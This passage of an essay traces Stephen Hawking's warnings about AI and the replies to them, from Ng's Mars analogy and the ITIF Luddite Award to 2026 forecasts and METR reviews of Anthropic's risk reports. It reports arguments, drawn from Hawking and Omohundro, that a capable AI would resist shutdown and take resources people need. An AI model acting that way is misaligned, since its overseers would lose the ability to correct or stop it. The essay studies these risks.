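Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made a famous retort to such warnings in an interview with the website Fusion, now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. The robotics site Robohub linked to Fusion's article on 27 February 2015, more than ten weeks before Hawking's Zeitgeist talk. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. The interviewer contrasted this view with those of Musk and Hawking, though Ng named neither in the quoted remarks.

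Part of the interview bears on the argument Hawking went on to make. Asked to project Moore's law forward 40 years, Ng answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His example was translation between English and Chinese. Programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. This is a good objection to any forecast that rests on faster hardware, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is centuries away, because a better algorithm could turn up at any time. Ng more or less granted this in a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, where he said that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and "none of us can predict when there will be one".

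He used the comparison again on 9 March 2016, at a conference that Higginbotham (2016) covered for Fortune in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He didn't object to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one. He was more worried about jobs, which he expected AI to start replacing within a couple of years, and he suggested paying people to study.

Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author in 2014, replied to Ng's Mars comparison in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on how far off the problem is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought the comparison was inaccurate, because companies were already spending huge sums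 on making AI more capable. He saw a closer parallel in a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The second point seems right. The asteroid is less convincing as an answer to Ng, who had said he did not know how to work productively on the problem. Engineers know roughly what an asteroid is and what might deflect it. In 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would be like, so early work on its goals might have been wasted. The real disagreement was about whether such work could be useful in advance, which an analogy can't settle.

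Another reply, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, objected to articles, including Fusion's, that contrasted worried celebrities with calm experts. It listed prominent AI researchers who took the danger seriously, including Shane Legg of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. It also cited a 2014 survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. People who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to answer the survey, but it still suggests that Hawking's figure of 100 years was not alarmist by specialists' standards.

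### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, held a panel in June 2015 titled *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity* (ITIF, 2015). That December, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for holding back innovation. Two of the nominations included Hawking. One was for "alarmists" predicting an AI apocalypse, among them Musk, and the other was for people who wanted to ban "killer robots", among them the linguist Noam Chomsky. On 19 January, ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won the public vote with 27%.

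ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award to a "loose coalition" of scientists and luminaries. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Hawking nor Musk was personally a Luddite, but accused them of "demonizing AI in the popular imagination". The press again focused on the famous names. Patel's article, *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, conceded below the headline that the award had "technically" gone to alarmists in general.

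Neither of ITIF's announcements mentions the Zeitgeist talk. Gizmodo linked the complaint about alarmists to the January 2015 open letter, and Silicon UK quoted Hawking's BBC interview in its report on the nominations. The talk may have added to the general impression that Hawking was an alarmist, but there is no sign that it prompted the award.

Gizmodo quoted Atkinson as saying that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, so worrying about it was premature, and that the campaign might dry up funding for AI research. His timeline was close to Hawking's own forecast, but Hawking thought people should prepare long before the machines arrived.

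Hawking's co-authors Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda ITIF was attacking, and that by ITIF's standard Alan Turing would count as a Luddite too. They argued that the hardest questions about keeping AI safe might take decades to answer. They also noted that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of public argument, including a billion dollars for the new company OpenAI. The funding drought Atkinson had predicted did not happen, though investment might have grown even faster without the warnings. They added that if the safety questions went unanswered, an accident like the flash crash could reduce public confidence in AI and slow research on it.

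ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the Association for Computing Machinery's blog, objected that the label "Luddite" cut off debate, and recalled that the original Luddites had been right to fear for their jobs. In April 2016 an editorial in the journal Nature criticised the award and, according to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns* (2016), defended "legitimate concerns" about AI. Nature's *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016) said that machines improving themselves beyond human control were an extreme scenario that "cannot be discounted", but that it was misleading to treat every concern about AI as a fear of that scenario. Its more immediate examples were mass surveillance, attacks on cities and industries that depend too heavily on AI, and weapons that make lethal decisions on their own.

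## Hawking's later warnings and the forecast in 2026

Hawking continued to speak about AI after the Zeitgeist talk, until a few months before his death in March 2018. He said more about why machines might be dangerous and who would profit from them. He seems not to have repeated the 100-year forecast during that time, but it reappeared in a book published after he died.

### The weapons letter and the Reddit answers

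Eleven weeks after the talk, Hawking signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which its organisers announced on 28 July at an international AI conference. The letter covered weapons such as small armed drones that search for and kill people who fit a description. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets. The signatories thought autonomous weapons were feasible within years.

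The letter shares the phrase "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" with the Zeitgeist talk, so Hawking had probably seen a draft, or both texts drew on the same source. The letter also gives a reason missing from the talk, which is that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need expensive materials that are hard to obtain. Once one major power developed them, others would follow. The signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned the machines, but thought it would also make starting a war easier.

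At Zeitgeist, Hawking had wanted to stop the whole arms race. The letter called for a narrower ban, on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and cited the agreements against chemical and biological weapons as precedents. Those precedents are only partly encouraging, because inspectors would have little to look for if autonomous weapons need no special materials. An army could presumably make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software.

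In October 2015 Hawking gave his fullest account of why a machine's goals matter, in answers to questions on Reddit. Users had sent more than 9,000 questions in a week, according to KSL's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA*, and he answered 11 of them about two months later. A teacher of AI asked what to tell students who imagined evil machines like those in the *Terminator* films. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking replied, in the text that the Future of Life Institute republished. He wrote that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He compared people to ants that drown when engineers flood their anthill for a hydroelectric project, even though the engineers don't hate ants.

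In the Zeitgeist talk, Hawking had not explained why a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous rather than just useless. A biologist raised the question with him on Reddit, writing that living things compete for resources because natural selection has favoured those that do, and that no such process has shaped AI. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could have any goals, but he cited the American AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that surviving and having more resources help with almost any goal. A very intelligent machine would therefore probably try to do both, whatever goal its makers had given it, and might take resources that people needed.

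This argument works best for open-ended goals. A machine that has to translate one book needs little more than the book and some electricity, but a machine that has to make as much money as possible can always use more resources. Unlike the ants, which had no say in what the engineers wanted, people can choose the machine's goals, and the danger depends heavily on which ones they choose.

Another questioner asked whether Hawking was warning about current systems or the distant future. He said the latter, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetimes. Because it might take decades to work out how to make AI beneficial, he wanted the research to start at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on". This answer clarifies when he thought alignment work should begin, which the phrase "when that happens"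 had left unclear.

Hawking also revised his view on jobs. At Zeitgeist he had said that automation might bring prosperity and equality, but now he said the result would depend on how people shared the wealth that machines produced. Everyone could live in luxurious leisure, or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners of the machines lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome. Alignment would not prevent it, since machines that did exactly what their owners wanted could still make everyone else poorer.

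### Cambridge, Wired and Lisbon

On 19 October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre that links four universities. The transcript is in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. The title comes from his conclusion that powerful AI would be one or the other and that "we do not yet know which". He had made much the same point at Zeitgeist, as one remark among many.

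His argument had changed more than his conclusion. He left out the earthworm and said there was "no deep difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can. This claim is about results, so it avoids the dispute over whether brains and computers work in the same way. But it comes close to assuming what he wanted to prove, that computers can match human intelligence. Anyone who doubted that conclusion, as Penrose did, would reject the premise. The premise also doesn't show that computers can exceed human intelligence, which he said followed too.

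Hawking could now point to recent successes, including self-driving cars and a computer's victory at Go, a game that DeepMind was still working on when Hassabis spoke at Zeitgeist. He also warned that AI might develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. That warning sounds more like *The Terminator* than his Reddit answers do, although a machine that resisted being switched off to finish a task might well look wilful to an observer.

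A year later he was gloomier, telling *Wired*, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether." IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'replace humans altogether'* took the remark from a Cambridge News report. He reasoned that since people design computer viruses, someone will design an AI that improves and replicates itself, and that this would be a new form of life. In 1996 he had already been willing to count computer viruses as alive. The comparison also adds a difficulty for alignment. People write viruses on purpose, so even if every large laboratory gave its machines the right goals, a hostile programmer could release one with the wrong goals.

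As in 2015, the press overstated Hawking's certainty. In *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, Price (2017) wrote for Fortune that Hawking thought robots would one day replace humanity completely, but Hawking had said only that they "may".

The following week Hawking addressed the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* (Detrick, 2017) dates the speech to Monday, which was 6 November, and *The Rise of Powerful AI* (Ingham) quotes it at length. Hawking listed three possible outcomes: AI might help people enormously, destroy them, or ignore them and leave them "sidelined". The third adds a separate risk, because people could lose their influence over the future without any machine attacking them.

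Hawking called himself an optimist and spent more time than before on what to do about AI. Some of his advice was vague, such as his call for "best practice and effective management" in developing AI. He repeated the January 2015 open letter's statement that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and added "for the benefit of humanity". More concretely, he described a draft report by members of the European Parliament that called for rules on robots and AI and for a European agency to supply technical and ethical expertise.

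### The chapter in the 2018 book

*Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, the AI chapter of Hawking's posthumous *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, reuses much of the Zeitgeist talk but changes the passage around the forecast.

| | Zeitgeist talk, 2015 | Book chapter, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Two years | Eighteen months |
| Moore's law | Has held "up to now" | The forecast applies "if" it continues |
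| Genetic engineering | Too slow to keep up with computers | Not part of the forecast |
| Forecast | Likely at some point in the next 100 years | The same |
| What comes just before "When that happens" | Computers overtake humans | An intelligence explosion |

The "if" is an improvement because it makes clear that the forecast depends on growth that might stop. The new doubling time is harder to understand. Over a century, doubling every 18 months produces about 100,000 times as much growth as doubling every two years. A gap that took 100 years to close at the slower rate would take 75 at the faster one, yet the forecast stayed at 100 years, which is another sign that Hawking did not calculate it from Moore's law.

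The change before "When that happens" matters more. In the talk, "that" was the moment when computers overtake people. In the chapter, two sentences from the Reddit answers, now run together, come in between. In them, Hawking says that an AI which becomes better than people at designing AI could improve itself without human help, until machines exceed our intelligence "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". He says only after this that people will need to ensure the computers have goals aligned with ours. Read literally, this puts alignment after the intelligence explosion, when people would be trying to correct the goals of machines far more intelligent than they are. He can't have meant that, since he later tells readers in the chapter to plan ahead. But the chapter leaves out his Reddit remark about starting research today, which would have prevented the misunderstanding. The book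 appeared after his death, so either he or an editor may have joined the passages.

Much of the rest of the chapter also comes from earlier statements, not all of them his. Hawking writes that others expect people to control technology "for a decently long time", a phrase Rollo Carpenter used in his reply to the BBC interview, but that he is "not so sure". He repeats the claim that automation will bring prosperity and equality, but leaves out his Reddit warning that the trend was towards inequality. He also returns to the link between brain and computer, which he recommended in 2001 as a way to keep machines from taking over and now presents as the future of communication.

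At the end of the chapter, Hawking answers the question of why people couldn't simply pull the plug with a joke. People ask a computer whether there is a God, and it says "There is now" and fuses the plug. Omohundro makes the point seriously, arguing that a machine can't reach its goal once it is switched off, so a capable machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Popular outlets repeated these warnings in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risks of AI. Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking Had Issued A Terrifying Warning About Unchecked AI* linked Hawking's warnings to the resignation, as did ИноСМИ's *Угроза для человечества* (2026), a Russian version of an article from the British site LADbible. The Russian article calls the BBC interview one of Hawking's last, though he gave it more than three years before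 he died, and does not mention the 100-year forecast.

### What forecasters expected

Hawking's forecast already looked cautious next to the 2014 survey of AI researchers. On average, they gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 75 years before the end of his forecast period.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides a more recent comparison. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. It asked about a commercial AI system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system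 exists. If this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. If we include that chance and treat the median answers as one person's, the probability is roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date falls in the late 2050s. These dates are later than those from 2014, but the milestone is very demanding and different people answered, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become more doubtful. Both surveys support Hawking's "likely", though his forecast risked little because it would be just as correct if machines overtook people in 2030 or in 2110.

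The panel may well be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that in an earlier round the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

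### What counts as overtaking

Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. If intelligence is measured by the hardest problem anyone can solve, AI has arguably overtaken people already.

The results are different for ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. That is a large gain in 13 months, but the model still fell short of the professional on most projects.

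Hawking didn't say at Zeitgeist which kind of overtaking he meant, so in 2026 someone could cite mathematics to argue that his forecast had already come true, or freelance work to argue that it hadn't yet. His Reddit answers provide a better test for his purposes, which is whether an AI is better than people at designing AI. He thought passing this test might start an intelligence explosion, and a machine could pass it while still being poor at many jobs.

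### Better methods or more chips

Hawking based the forecast on faster hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Andrew Ng said in 2015 that human-level AI would need new algorithms and ideas, and on this point he was closer to the truth than Hawking.

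The timing of progress fits Kaplan's account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on the organisation's index of AI ability began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Moore's law alone would not produce such an acceleration, although heavier spending on chips could have contributed.

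Progress may have sped up again since then. OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) showed that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The faster period is less than a year long, and the measure excludes what models learn through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

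If methods matter more than chips, governments will find it harder to control AI by monitoring chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) raised this problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its models from that year, so its largest ones may have needed more computing power.

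Hardware still matters in another way, because researchers need it to test new methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If AI quadruples research labour but computing power stays the same, progress becomes only about 2.1 times faster, because ideas have to wait to be tested. Progress becomes four times faster only if computing power also quadruples. An intelligence explosion that depended on machine researchers alone would therefore be slower than Hawking's account suggests, unless the machines also found ways to learn more from each experiment.

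Tadepalli was responding to METR's estimate that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and that AI had caused 80% of the acceleration. He argued that AI's share falls below half once the growth in computing power is counted. Separating AI from computing power is somewhat artificial, since he also thinks AI gave Anthropic reason to buy more computing power by making its researchers more productive. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

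On either estimate, machines were already helping to design better machines, as Hawking had expected in 1998, but they still needed human help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

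### Whether the goals are aligned

By 2026 alignment work was part of AI development, and outside experts could examine a company's claims about it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one such claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

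Their review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. Even so, their explanation for the low risk is troubling given Hawking's forecast. Limited ability protects people only until machines become more capable, so that protection would end at about the time he said aligned goals would be needed.

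Kaplan also wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In his last book, Hawking wrote that an intelligence explosion might begin with almost the same process, an AI improving itself "without human help".
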